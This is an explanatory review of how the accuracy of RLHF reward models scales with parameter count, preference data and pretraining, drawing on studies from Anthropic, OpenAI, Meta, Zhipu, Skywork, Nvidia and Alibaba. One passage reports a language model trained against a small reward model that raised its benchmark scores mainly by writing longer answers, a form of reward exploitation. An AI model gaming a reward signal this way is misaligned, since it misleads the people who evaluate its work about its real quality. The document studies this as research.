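Accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / (8 · 10⁴))

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons would therefore score 72%. This relationship is called log-linear because accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time the number of parameters or comparisons is multiplied by a fixed factor.

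The formula does not specify the base of the logarithm, which affects the predicted gain. Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters adds 1.6 points with natural logarithms (0.007 × 2.303), 0.7 points with base 10 and 2.3 points with base 2. The logarithm is most likely natural, because the paper's appendices use the same symbol for natural logarithms. For example, they give log(64) as about 4.2, whereas the base-10 value is 1.8. If so, accuracy rises by 0.5 points per doubling of model size and by 1.0 point per doubling of data. The largest model has 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, for a predicted difference of 5.8 points.

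Larger models could learn preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness together with less interference between them, a benefit that accuracy on one dataset doesn't measure. When Bai and colleagues trained on both datasets and gave the harmlessness pairs ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

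The log-linear trend did not hold when Anthropic trained its models on OpenAI's summary data. The learning curves changed so sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters that Bai and colleagues did not offer a simple formula. They suggest this might be because a model with about 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. A reward model much smaller than that may miss errors that one of similar size can detect. This could also explain why the helpfulness trend was smooth, since models with 52 billion parameters wrote most of the replies in the helpfulness data and no reward model in the series was larger.

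This explanation is still a guess, because OpenAI's summaries came from several sources, including people and smaller models, and nobody in these projects varied the size of the model that wrote the text while keeping everything else fixed. But if the break was a jump in accuracy, the earlier estimate of 1.8 points per doubling would be too high for models already above a few billion parameters. OpenAI's seven models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, so they fell on both sides of the break, and a straight line fitted across a jump is steeper than the trend on either side.

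### Llama 2 and ChatGLM, 2023 and 2024

By 2023, Meta had collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, far more than any of the earlier projects. The comparisons came in 14 batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the data as it accumulated and tested them on pairs held out from the same collection. Larger models were more accurate for a similar amount of data, and accuracy was still rising when all the data had been used.

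*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for the Llama 2 reward models of about 61% at 7 billion parameters, 61% at 13 billion and 64% at 70 billion. From 7 to 70 billion, that is a gain of about 0.9 points per doubling of model size. If the figures are rounded to the nearest point, the true slope could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 points per doubling, and the lack of a gain between 7 and 13 billion means little, since those sizes are less than one doubling apart.

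Meta's curve for data is harder to interpret because it reflects changes in the comparisons as well as growth in their number. Each batch included answers from newer and better chat models, and raters increasingly marked the preferred answer as only "negligibly better" or said that they were unsure.

Meta also asked GPT-4, which had not been trained on Meta's labels, to choose the better answer in each helpfulness pair. GPT-4 agreed with the raters 58.6% of the time, while Meta's helpfulness model agreed 63.2% of the time. GPT-4 was the more capable language model, so greater general ability did not guarantee better predictions of these raters' choices.

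Hou, Niu and colleagues trained reward models for ChatGLM, a chatbot from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on 221,866 comparisons in which annotators weighed helpfulness and safety together. They tested the models on pairs from a separate human evaluation with 400 Chinese instructions, and checked the labels carefully. The 6-billion-parameter model reached 59% accuracy and the 32-billion-parameter model 65%. The researchers call this gain marginal and take it as a sign that scaling has limited benefits, partly because the larger model only matched Meta's 70-billion-parameter one.

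A gain of 6 points over 2.4 doublings is 2.5 points per doubling, the steepest of the five slopes. The comparison with Llama 2 is weak evidence of a limit, because the two companies used different test sets, and 65% may be close to the highest achievable accuracy on one and far below it on the other.

The slope is very uncertain. Hou, Niu and colleagues do not give the number of test pairs. If there was one for each of the 400 instructions, the 95% interval for the slope would run from about 0.5 to 4.5 points per doubling, even assuming that the two models' errors overlapped considerably. The true interval may be wider, since annotators in the human evaluation declared a tie more than half the time. On the training data, which had far more pairs, accuracy rose from 64% to 68%, or 1.7 points per doubling.

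*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, measured how the size of a reward model affects the language model trained with it. Hou, Du and colleagues did not report pairwise accuracy. They trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train a 9-billion-parameter language model. Before this training, the language model averaged 50.7% on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. When it wrote four answers per prompt during training, the average rose to 52.3% with the smaller reward model and 53.5% with the larger one. With 16 answers per prompt, the larger reward model's advantage shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6.

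The result was different on AlignBench, a set of open-ended questions in Chinese. After leaving out the questions on mathematics and reasoning, Hou, Du and colleagues found that the smaller reward model produced the better language model. They suggest that larger reward models overfit noise in the preference labels. This is consistent with the training data, since the reward models learned mathematics and coding from answers marked right or wrong and everything else from preference pairs, but the researchers did not test the explanation by cleaning the labels or adding noise to them. An AI judge usually scores AlignBench answers, so it is also possible that the larger reward model learned the human preferences better but the judge's scores did not match those preferences.

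### Why the slopes differ

The table collects the five slopes. Those for Anthropic assume natural logarithms, and those for Llama 2 and ChatGLM come from the accuracies above.

| Project | Reward model sizes | Training pairs | Points per doubling of size | Points per doubling of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020), summaries | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
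| Nakano and colleagues (2021), web answers | 760 million to 175 billion | Up to about 16,000 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Bai and colleagues (2022), helpfulness | 13 million to 52 billion | Up to about 91,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Meta (2023), Llama 2 | 7 to 70 billion | Up to about 1.4 million | About 0.9 | – |
| Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024), ChatGLM | 6 and 32 billion | 221,866 | About 2.5 | – |

Going from 1 to 10 billion parameters is 3.3 doublings, which adds between 1.3 and 8 points of accuracy, depending on the slope used. Sampling error can explain the high ChatGLM figure, but not the gap between OpenAI's two projects.

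Noise in the test labels explains part of the differences, because it shrinks measured gains. Agreement was 72% on OpenAI's summary pairs and only about 63% on Anthropic's sample of helpfulness pairs. If models improved at predicting the majority's choice equally fast on both tasks, a slope of 1.8 on the summaries would become 1.4 on the helpfulness data with disagreement spread evenly across pairs, or 1.1 with all of it coming from pairs that split labelers evenly. The measured slope was 0.5, so noise of this kind accounts for less than half of the gap on a proportional scale. The true share is probably smaller still, because the 63% is agreement between crowdworkers and staff.

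The effect of model size also depends on the task. A rater who compares two summaries has the original post, and many of the differences are in accuracy and completeness. Larger language models read more accurately, as the test with swapped roles shows. In an open conversation, the choice between two replies may depend more on tone or length, which a small model can detect about as well as a large one. Anthropic's experiment with the summary data supports this explanation, because the same family of models followed different trends on Anthropic's data and OpenAI's.

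WebGPT's raters also judged accuracy, so on this account its slope should have been steeper than it was. One likely reason is the small amount of training data. Its 16,000 comparisons may be too few for a large model to learn which of the many differences it can detect matter to raters. The data slope of 1.8 points, the highest in the table, fits this explanation. Data volume does not explain the whole table, though, because Anthropic had more comparisons than the OpenAI summary project and still found a much shallower slope.

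The range of model sizes also affects the slope. If gains shrink as models grow, a series that extends to 175 billion parameters will have a lower average slope than one that stops at 13 billion. Anthropic's shallow slope doesn't fit this pattern, since its series started with the smallest model. The size of the model that wrote the answers may matter more. In the two projects with the shallowest slopes, most answers came from models as large as the largest reward model, so the reward models may have been too small to catch many of the mistakes in the answers. Five projects that differ in several ways at once are too few to separate these causes.

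### Why accuracy cannot keep rising in a straight line

A log-linear formula cannot hold indefinitely because accuracy has a ceiling, which models can reach soon. On the news summaries the ceiling is between 67% and 79%, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model already scored 66.5%. If accuracy kept rising by 1.7 points per doubling, it would pass 67% at about 8 billion parameters and 79% at about a trillion, so the gains must slow somewhere in that range. With Anthropic's shallower slope, the same gain of 12.6 points would take 26 doublings, so the formula would fail only at sizes that nobody can train.

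In a more realistic curve, each doubling removes a fixed share of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 80%, a model scores 64%, and each doubling removes a tenth of the remaining distance. The first doubling adds 1.6 points, the second 1.4 and the third 1.3. After four doublings the model scores 69.5%, and a straight line between the first and last scores is never more than 0.3 points from the true curve. With 5,000 test pairs, each measured score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so researchers could not tell the curve from the line.

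The difference becomes large outside the measured range. After ten doublings, the curve reaches 74.4%, while a line that continues at the initial 1.6 points per doubling reaches the ceiling of 80%. A good log-linear fit can therefore reasonably estimate the gain between two sizes in the middle of a series, but it is a poor guide to where the gains will end.

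## Experiments on model size with public benchmarks, 2025 and 2026

Public benchmarks let every developer test on the same pairs, which removes one of the differences that made the laboratories' slopes hard to compare. The most useful series for studying size is Skywork-Reward-V2, from the Chinese company Skywork AI. Liu and colleagues trained scalar reward models on four sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open language models, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They trained all seven on the same 26 million preference pairs, almost 300 times as many as Anthropic used in 2022, so a shortage of training data is an unlikely reason for any flattening of accuracy as model size increases.

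Most of these labels are not human votes. People checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and language models and earlier reward models labelled or filtered the rest. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of the pairs have a fairly objective answer. A model could learn this data well and still be mediocre at predicting what visitors to Chatbot Arena like.

### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters

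The table gives the Qwen3 scores in percent on four benchmarks, followed by the points per doubling between neighbouring sizes.

| Benchmark | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Per doubling, 0.6B to 1.7B | Per doubling, 1.7B to 4B | Per doubling, 4B to 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.3 | 67.6 | 69.5 | 70.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| PPE Correctness | 68.3 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
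| RM-Bench, Hard | 54.8 | 59.7 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 61.3 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

Accuracy on PPE Preference rose by 5.3 points over 3.7 doublings of model size, or 1.4 points per doubling, which is well within the range that laboratories found with their own raters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model already matched GPT-4o, which scored 67.7% when Liu and colleagues used it as a judge.

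Scores on RewardBench 2 rose by 4.5 points per doubling of model size, about three times the 1.4 points on PPE Preference. Much of the difference comes from RewardBench 2's scoring, which passes a prompt only if the model rates the right answer above all three wrong ones. If those three comparisons were independent, the rise from 61.3% to 78.2% of prompts passed would correspond to a rise in pairwise accuracy from about 85% to about 92%, or 1.9 points per doubling. Scores on PPE Correctness, which uses pairs as PPE Preference does, rose by 1.8 points per doubling. The difference between 1.4 and 1.8 is within sampling error, and disagreement among voters shrinks the measured gains on PPE Preference. In this model family, size therefore helped about as much with predicting human votes as with recognising correct answers.

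Increasing model size helped most where style favoured the wrong answer. On these hard RM-Bench comparisons, the smallest model did little better than chance and the largest reached 70.1%. Where style favoured the correct answer, accuracy rose only from 90.3% to 91.9%.

All four curves rise more slowly between 4 and 8 billion parameters than between 1.7 and 4 billion. The standard errors given here for this drop in slope assume a correlation of 0.5 between any two models' item scores. On PPE Preference, the drop is within sampling error, at 0.4 points per doubling with a standard error of 0.6, and a straight line fits the last three sizes well. On RewardBench 2, the drop is 3.1 with a standard error of 1.9, which is large because the final score weights six domains equally and three of them have fewer than 200 prompts. The drop slightly exceeds two standard errors only on PPE Correctness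 (3.0, with a standard error of 1.4) and the hard part of RM-Bench (4.4, with a standard error of 2.0).

The evidence for a bend is weakest on the only one of the four benchmarks that records human preference. Accuracy on that benchmark was still rising at 8 billion parameters, where the last gain of 1.1 points was two to three standard errors above zero. The last gain on PPE Correctness was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

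Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues released one model per size, so if the 4-billion-parameter model happened to turn out well, the gain up to that size would look larger and the gain after it smaller on several benchmarks at once. JudgeBench had the opposite pattern. Scores rose from 67.6% to 72.9%, fell to 69.5% at 4 billion, and rose to 73.4% at 8 billion. The dip is probably noise, since the benchmark has only 350 pairs.

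*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 54.5%, 64.4% and 67.0% for three of the Qwen3 models on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where Liu and colleagues had reported 59.7%, 67.9% and 70.1%. The models and test items were the same, so the gaps of 3 to 5 points must come from something else, perhaps the prompt format or numerical precision. A difference of a few points between scores from different papers may therefore have nothing to do with the models. In both sets of scores, accuracy improves more slowly after 4 billion parameters.

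In RewardBench 2, the effect of model size varied widely between skills. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 58.2% to 79.8% on factual errors, from 71.6% to 77.0% on mathematics, and from 40.0% to 49.1% on precise instruction following. The largest rise, from 34.0% to 72.9%, was in Ties, the domain with several right answers per prompt. Ties has only 102 of the 1,865 prompts but counts for a sixth of the final score, so it accounted for 6.5 points of the 16.9-point overall gain.

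One domain, Focus, tests whether an answer stays on topic. Accuracy there levels off, at 96.6% for models with 4 billion parameters and 96.4% for those with 8 billion, because there were hardly any errors left to remove.

### The gap between Llama and Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters

The smaller Llama models scored within 0.2 percentage points of estimates interpolated from the Qwen3 results. On PPE Preference, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.6%, compared with an estimate of 66.4%, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.1%, compared with 68.9%.

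The two families' scores diverge at 8 billion parameters, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.3% and Qwen3-8B scored 70.6%. This 6.7-point gap is larger than the 5.3 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Sampling error can't explain it, because the standard error of the difference is at most half a point. If Qwen3 kept gaining 1.4 points per doubling, it would need more than 200 billion parameters to match Llama-3.1-8B. Llama gained 1.6 points per doubling between 1 and 3 billion parameters and 5.8 between 3 and 8 billion.

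Llama-3.1-8B also leads on benchmarks other than PPE Preference, by 5.9 points on RewardBench 2, 8.3 on PPE Correctness and 16.4 on the hard part of RM-Bench.

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma backbones to check that their data worked with other model families. The table lists those scores next to the main ones.

| Backbone | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench 2 |
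|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.6 | 67.4 | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.1 | 72.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.9 | 71.2 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.9 | 82.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 70.1 | 73.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.9 | 73.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 73.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 |

Gemma-2-9B scored almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B on PPE Preference, so the Llama result is not an isolated case. In both families, scores rose sharply with the step up to 8 or 9 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B scored lower than a Qwen3 model a quarter of its size. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 66.4% and 77.3% on PPE Preference, about twice the spread across Qwen3 sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the 4-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than the 1-billion-parameter model.

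The scores for the extra backbones may be less reliable than the main results. For one outside model based on Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports 59.7% on PPE Preference in its main listing but 55.4% in the backbone comparison. A 4.3-point error would not close the gap between Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but it could easily reverse the order of the two Gemma 3 models.

The Qwen models may be worse starting points for predicting preferences. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, an Nvidia study of language model training. Their reward model based on Qwen3-14B scored 91.7% on RewardBench 1, compared with 93.2% for one based on the older Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that Alibaba optimised Qwen3 mainly for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and code, at the expense of general preferences.

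The Skywork results fit this explanation poorly, since Qwen3-8B beat Qwen2.5-7B by 4.2 points on PPE Preference and by 11 on RewardBench 2. Qwen3 also trails Llama by more on PPE Correctness than on human votes. PPE Correctness consists largely of questions about mathematics, science and code, so a reasoning specialist should do relatively well on it.

Training settings are another possible explanation. During development, Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8-billion-parameter models and 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the smaller ones. For the final runs, they switched to 3 × 10⁻⁶ and batches of 10,240 pairs at every size, and saw no change in final performance. Both 8-billion-parameter models therefore trained under the same settings, but the shared learning rate could still suit Llama better than Qwen3. Training Qwen3-8B at several learning rates would show whether it does, and would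 take a modest amount of compute.

Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect of this kind. Their Qwen3-14B reward model scored 46.4% on RewardBench 1 in the backbone's "thinking" mode, in which Qwen3 normally reasons before it answers. Turning that mode off raised the score to 91.7% without changing the model's capacity. Skywork's Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% on the same benchmark, so it can't have had a problem this large, but a milder mismatch between backbone and input format might lower a score by a few points without anyone noticing.

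The most serious concern is that the training data may contain benchmark pairs. Liu and colleagues gathered their pairs from more than 40 public sources and removed any that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, used a language model to discard coincidental matches, and found no real overlap, though such searches can miss paraphrased prompts.

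Overlap alone also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B, which trained on the same pairs, didn't benefit. One backbone might memorise more than another in a single pass through the data, but nobody has shown that this happened here. The finished benchmark couldn't have been in the pretraining data for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B, because Meta and Google released both models before Frick and colleagues published it.

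Training on Chatbot Arena votes helps predict other Arena votes, even when the two sets do not overlap. In a separate test of public datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on 100,000 Arena votes alone. It scored 69.4% on PPE Preference, the highest score from any single dataset they tried. That is almost 8 points below Llama-3.1-8B, so familiarity with Arena voters is not enough to explain the result.

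The training data may also suit Llama because earlier reward models helped select the pairs. If those models had Llama backbones, the pairs they kept would tend to be easy for a Llama model to learn. Filtering the data again with a Qwen3 reward model would show whether the gap shrinks.

Two other results suggest that at least part of Llama's lead is real. On a private set of human choices, Llama-3.1-8B matched the human choice 81.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% for Qwen3-4B and 71.0% for Qwen3-1.7B. Leaked public benchmarks can't inflate those scores, although the raters may have followed the same guidelines as the people who checked the training data. Liu and colleagues also used two of the reward models to train two language models with reinforcement learning. Average scores on four chat benchmarks were 2.7 and 2.1 points higher with the Llama-3.1-8B reward model than with Qwen3-4B.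 Neither comparison includes Qwen3-8B, so some of the advantage may be due to size.

### What the gap means for a ceiling near 70%

If Llama-3.1-8B's score of 77.3% on PPE Preference is genuine, the benchmark's accuracy ceiling for all models is at least 76.6%, after allowing for sampling error. The Qwen3 scores alone might suggest a ceiling a little above 70%.

Three other results were also above 70%. Gemma-2-9B scored 76.9%. A version of the Llama model that also trained on 14 million discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, scored 79.8%. Liu and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of all the language models they had used as annotators, and this panel scored 75.7%. The panel's result is the most independent of the three because its members were general-purpose models that never trained on the Skywork pairs. A ceiling near 70% is possible only if all four scores are misleading.

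Voters could plausibly be consistent enough to allow scores this high. By the formula that links rater agreement to the ceiling, a ceiling of 77.3% is possible if two voters would agree on at least 65% of pairs, and a ceiling of 79.8% is possible if they would agree on at least 68%. Most published agreement rates are higher than that.

Disagreement among voters does not explain why Qwen3-8B reached only 70.6%. If each vote matched the majority's view 84% of the time on every pair, Qwen3-8B would pick the majority's choice on about 80% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B on about 90%, so Qwen3-8B would still have much room to improve. The cause could be the backbone, the training settings or how well the two suit each other.

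The Skywork series doesn't show where the human preference curve flattens above 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues expected larger backbones to do better but left them out because of the cost of training and running them.

### From 7 to 72 billion parameters

For the larger sizes, Wang and colleagues trained four reward models, with Qwen2.5 backbones of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on 82,000 pairs of answers. About 46,000 pairs came from two of Nvidia's human preference datasets. For the rest, they gave a strong language model a slightly off-topic version of each prompt and paired its fluent but irrelevant answer with a good answer from a weaker model. A reward model can't get these pairs right just by preferring the more polished text.

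The table gives the accuracy of each reward model on RewardBench 1, in percent.

| Backbone size | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 92.0 | 96.7 | 85.1 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 96.9 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 96.6 |
| 32B | 93.6 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 97.1 |
| 72B | 95.2 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 93.9 | 98.4 |

Overall accuracy rose by 3.2 points over 3.4 doublings in model size, or 0.9 per doubling. The gains were 1.2 points per doubling from 7 to 14 billion parameters, 0.3 from 14 to 32 billion and 1.4 from 32 to 72 billion. Each score has a standard error of about half a point, so a steady gain of 0.9 per doubling fits the data about as well as a plateau followed by a recovery. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy keeps improving with size, which the results clearly support over the whole range.

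Because these scores are close to 100%, the gain in percentage points understates the improvement. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 4.9%, or by about 14% per doubling of model size. For Skywork's Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, it fell by about 20% per doubling on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two series used different data and backbones, but it suggests that gains shrink gradually rather than stop at a particular size.

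None of this bears directly on human preference, because the scores leave out the Prior Sets.

Malik and colleagues built reward models on Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8% and the 70-billion-parameter model 76.1%, a gain of 1.1 points per doubling of model size. The larger model was better by 11.9 points on Ties, 8.2 on mathematics and 7.0 on factual errors, but worse by 4.2 on Focus, 2.5 on precise instruction following and 1.2 on safety. Skywork's model with the same 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 84.1%, so changing the training data raised the score by over three times as much as adding 62 billion parameters.

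### Whether size still helps in use

A reward model's accuracy can level off while the language models trained with it keep improving. CodeScaler, a reward model for computer programs, is a small example. Zhu and colleagues started from Skywork's Qwen3 reward models and trained them further on about 52,600 pairs of programs. In each pair, one program passed every test for its problem and the other failed at least one. They then used three sizes of the reward model to choose the best of eight programs and to train an 8-billion-parameter language model.

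| CodeScaler size | RM-Bench (%) | Problems solved, best of eight (%) | Problems solved after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| 4B | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 8B | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

CodeScaler's gain on RM-Bench fell from 3.3 points per doubling of model size to 1.2 as the models grew. Its backbones come from the Skywork models, so this isn't independent evidence that gains shrink with size. But the benefit in reinforcement learning barely fell, from 1.5 points per doubling to 1.4, and the benefit in best-of-eight selection rose from 1.3 to 4.3.

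The last figure is uncertain because another comparison in the same paper gives 42.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model, which would reduce the gain to 3.1 points. Two of the four coding tests have fewer than 500 problems, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring model sizes may well be noise.

In the Nvidia experiment, Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of sizes, using their reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The largest reward model gave the best score on ArenaHard, where an AI judges answers to difficult user prompts. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest one did. On code, the choice of reward model changed the results by less than 1%.

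With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model raised its scores mainly by writing longer answers. Its ArenaHard score fell substantially once the researchers applied style control, which corrects for features such as length. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The two reward models differ by only 3.2 points on RewardBench 1, which gives little indication of this difference in behavior. Wang and colleagues think that scores on the benchmark are too close to the maximum for further gains to matter, and that a reward model's resistance to such exploitation matters more.

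Training was also less stable with the smaller reward model. One run collapsed after about 350 steps, and training lasted 950 steps only after the researchers changed how they averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards. The runs with the 72-billion-parameter reward model did not need these changes, but they also used a different language model, which may account for some of the added stability.

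Raychev and colleagues studied generative reward models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all based on Qwen3. Each judged pairs of stories written by a 4-billion-parameter language model, which was trained on those judgments as it continued writing. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge then rated the results on an Elo scale. Among reward models that answered immediately, the 4-billion one produced a story-writer rated 1467, the 8-billion one 1513 and the 14-billion one 1630, averaged over the five best points in each run. The 163-point gap between the first and last of these means that the 32-billion judge would be expected to prefer the story-writer trained with the 14-billion reward model about 72% of the time. Increasing the reward model's size therefore continued to help well after it exceeded the size of the model being trained.

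Scores rose less regularly with size for reward models that reasoned before answering, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter one (1488 against 1437). A fit to all 16 combinations of size and format gives a gain of 136 Elo points per doubling of reward model size for models that answered immediately and 116 for models that reasoned first. These slopes are rough because the fit has six adjustable coefficients and only one training run per combination.

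The 32-billion-parameter judge is also a Qwen3 model, and its ratings were the training labels for all the smaller models. A larger reward model may therefore do well in this experiment partly because it imitates the judge more closely. Only human readers could tell whether the stories improved as much as their ratings.

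## Experiments on pretraining scale

For a reward model, "pretraining scale" can mean either the amount of text used to pretrain the backbone or the number of cheap preference pairs, such as forum votes, that the model trained on before the main preference data. Developers can increase either without changing the parameter count. Researchers have tested up to 15 million cheap pairs, but nobody seems to have measured how the amount of pretraining text affects a reward model's accuracy.

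### How much text went into the backbone

No published study appears to have trained reward models from a series of pretraining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Some developers publish these checkpoints, so a researcher could simply train a reward model from each one on the same preference pairs and test them all on the same benchmark. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such a series to study reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its checkpoints come from OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and range from 5 billion to 3,896 billion tokens of training text, which is 9.6 doublings at a fixed model size.

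The closest evidence comes from language models that learn to solve problems by reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the rate of improvement depended mainly on the number of pretraining tokens. For the same number of tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model solved more mathematics problems than a 1-billion-parameter model but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased its gain substantially. Pretraining text therefore affects models that write answers, separately from model size. It may also affect models that judge answers, but both results are about reasoning, so they provide little evidence about predicting which of two chat answers people prefer.

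Pretraining on more text does not always improve a model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and finds that the one trained on 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than the one trained on 4.9 trillion. A reward model study that used only two checkpoints could easily mistake whether more pretraining helps or hurts.

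Comparing finished model families can't replace this experiment, because families also differ in their pretraining text, architecture and later training. The later training affects accuracy too. Malik and colleagues built reward models on Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, two 8-billion-parameter chat models that share a pretrained base. The reward models differed in accuracy, and the capabilities that each chat model had gained after pretraining seemed to carry over to its reward model.

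### Preference pretraining on forum votes

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced preference pretraining at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They trained models on preference pairs from public websites and then fine-tuned them on small sets of human choices. Preference pretraining raised accuracy when they fine-tuned on 500 or 5,000 human pairs, but only in models above about a billion parameters. They didn't study how the benefit changes with the number of website pairs.

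Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University took up that question in *WorldPM*. They first compared preference pairs from StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Quora. From each question they drew two replies with different net votes and marked the one with more votes as preferred. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs scored 62.8% on PPE Preference, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 62.9%, so training on mathematics answers carried over to ordinary chat at least as well as training on the whole network.

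For the main experiment, the team collected about 15 million StackExchange pairs and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. In the three adversarial sets, the rejected answers are well written but contain an error, leave something out or miss the point. Six sets test correctness. The other three are subjective and use the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE Preference, the expert ratings in HelpSteer2 and GPT-4's helpfulness judgments in RMB.

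| Tests | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss falls with more pairs | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Correctness | No improvement on any test | Slight improvement on two tests, rising loss on harder ones | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective | No improvement with more pairs, clearly different from the larger models | No improvement with more pairs | No improvement with more pairs, about the same as 7 billion |

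On the correctness tests, the 72-billion-parameter model learned from the forum votes, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not. Both trained on the same pairs, so the smaller model's flat curve reflects its lack of capacity, not a lack of information about correctness in the votes. The subjective tests are harder to interpret, since neither more pairs nor the step from 7 to 72 billion parameters reduced the loss.

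### Style control

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that, because of style, a reward model could get better at judging content and still match fewer votes in Chatbot Arena. People who vote there tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, and a reward model may stop relying on length as it improves.

To test this, they adapted a regression from Chatbot Arena. For a pair of answers A and B, it starts with the difference in the reward model's scores:

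D = r_A − r_B

It then compares four style features: the number of tokens, lists, headers and bold passages. If *f* is the amount of one feature in an answer, the style difference is:

Z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

The researchers normalise each of these differences and combine them with the score difference, using a weight α for the score and a weight β for each feature:

R = αD + β₁Z₁ + β₂Z₂ + β₃Z₃ + β₄Z₄

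The logistic function turns R into the probability that A is preferred. The researchers fit the five weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the test labels. For the comparison without style control, they set every β to zero but still fit α.

For example, suppose A has 300 tokens and B has 100, so the length difference is 0.5 before normalisation. The reward model scores A 0.4 lower than B, so it would pick B on its own. If α is 1 and the weight on length is 1.5, R is −0.4 + 0.75 = 0.35, so the combined prediction is A, with a probability of 59%. Style control leaves the voters' preference for length in the labels but adds it equally to every reward model's predictions, so models no longer score lower for lacking it.

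After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena votes. It was still slightly worse on GPT-4's labels, and the HelpSteer2 results hardly changed. The difference between corrected and uncorrected results widened with model size and with the number of pairs, as one would expect if better models rely less on style.

Other measurements support the same account. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the models' choices correlated with length more strongly than the voters' choices, but this correlation tended to weaken as training went on and as models grew. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters preferred the longer reply but only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant on the longer-preferred pairs and rose steadily on the shorter-preferred pairs.

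The models also picked the best of 256 answers to each prompt in two AI-judged tests. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to favor concise answers, the choices kept improving up to 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge simply picks the best output "from a human perspective", the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 0.6 million pairs. The different instructions may explain the different results, but the tests also use different prompts.

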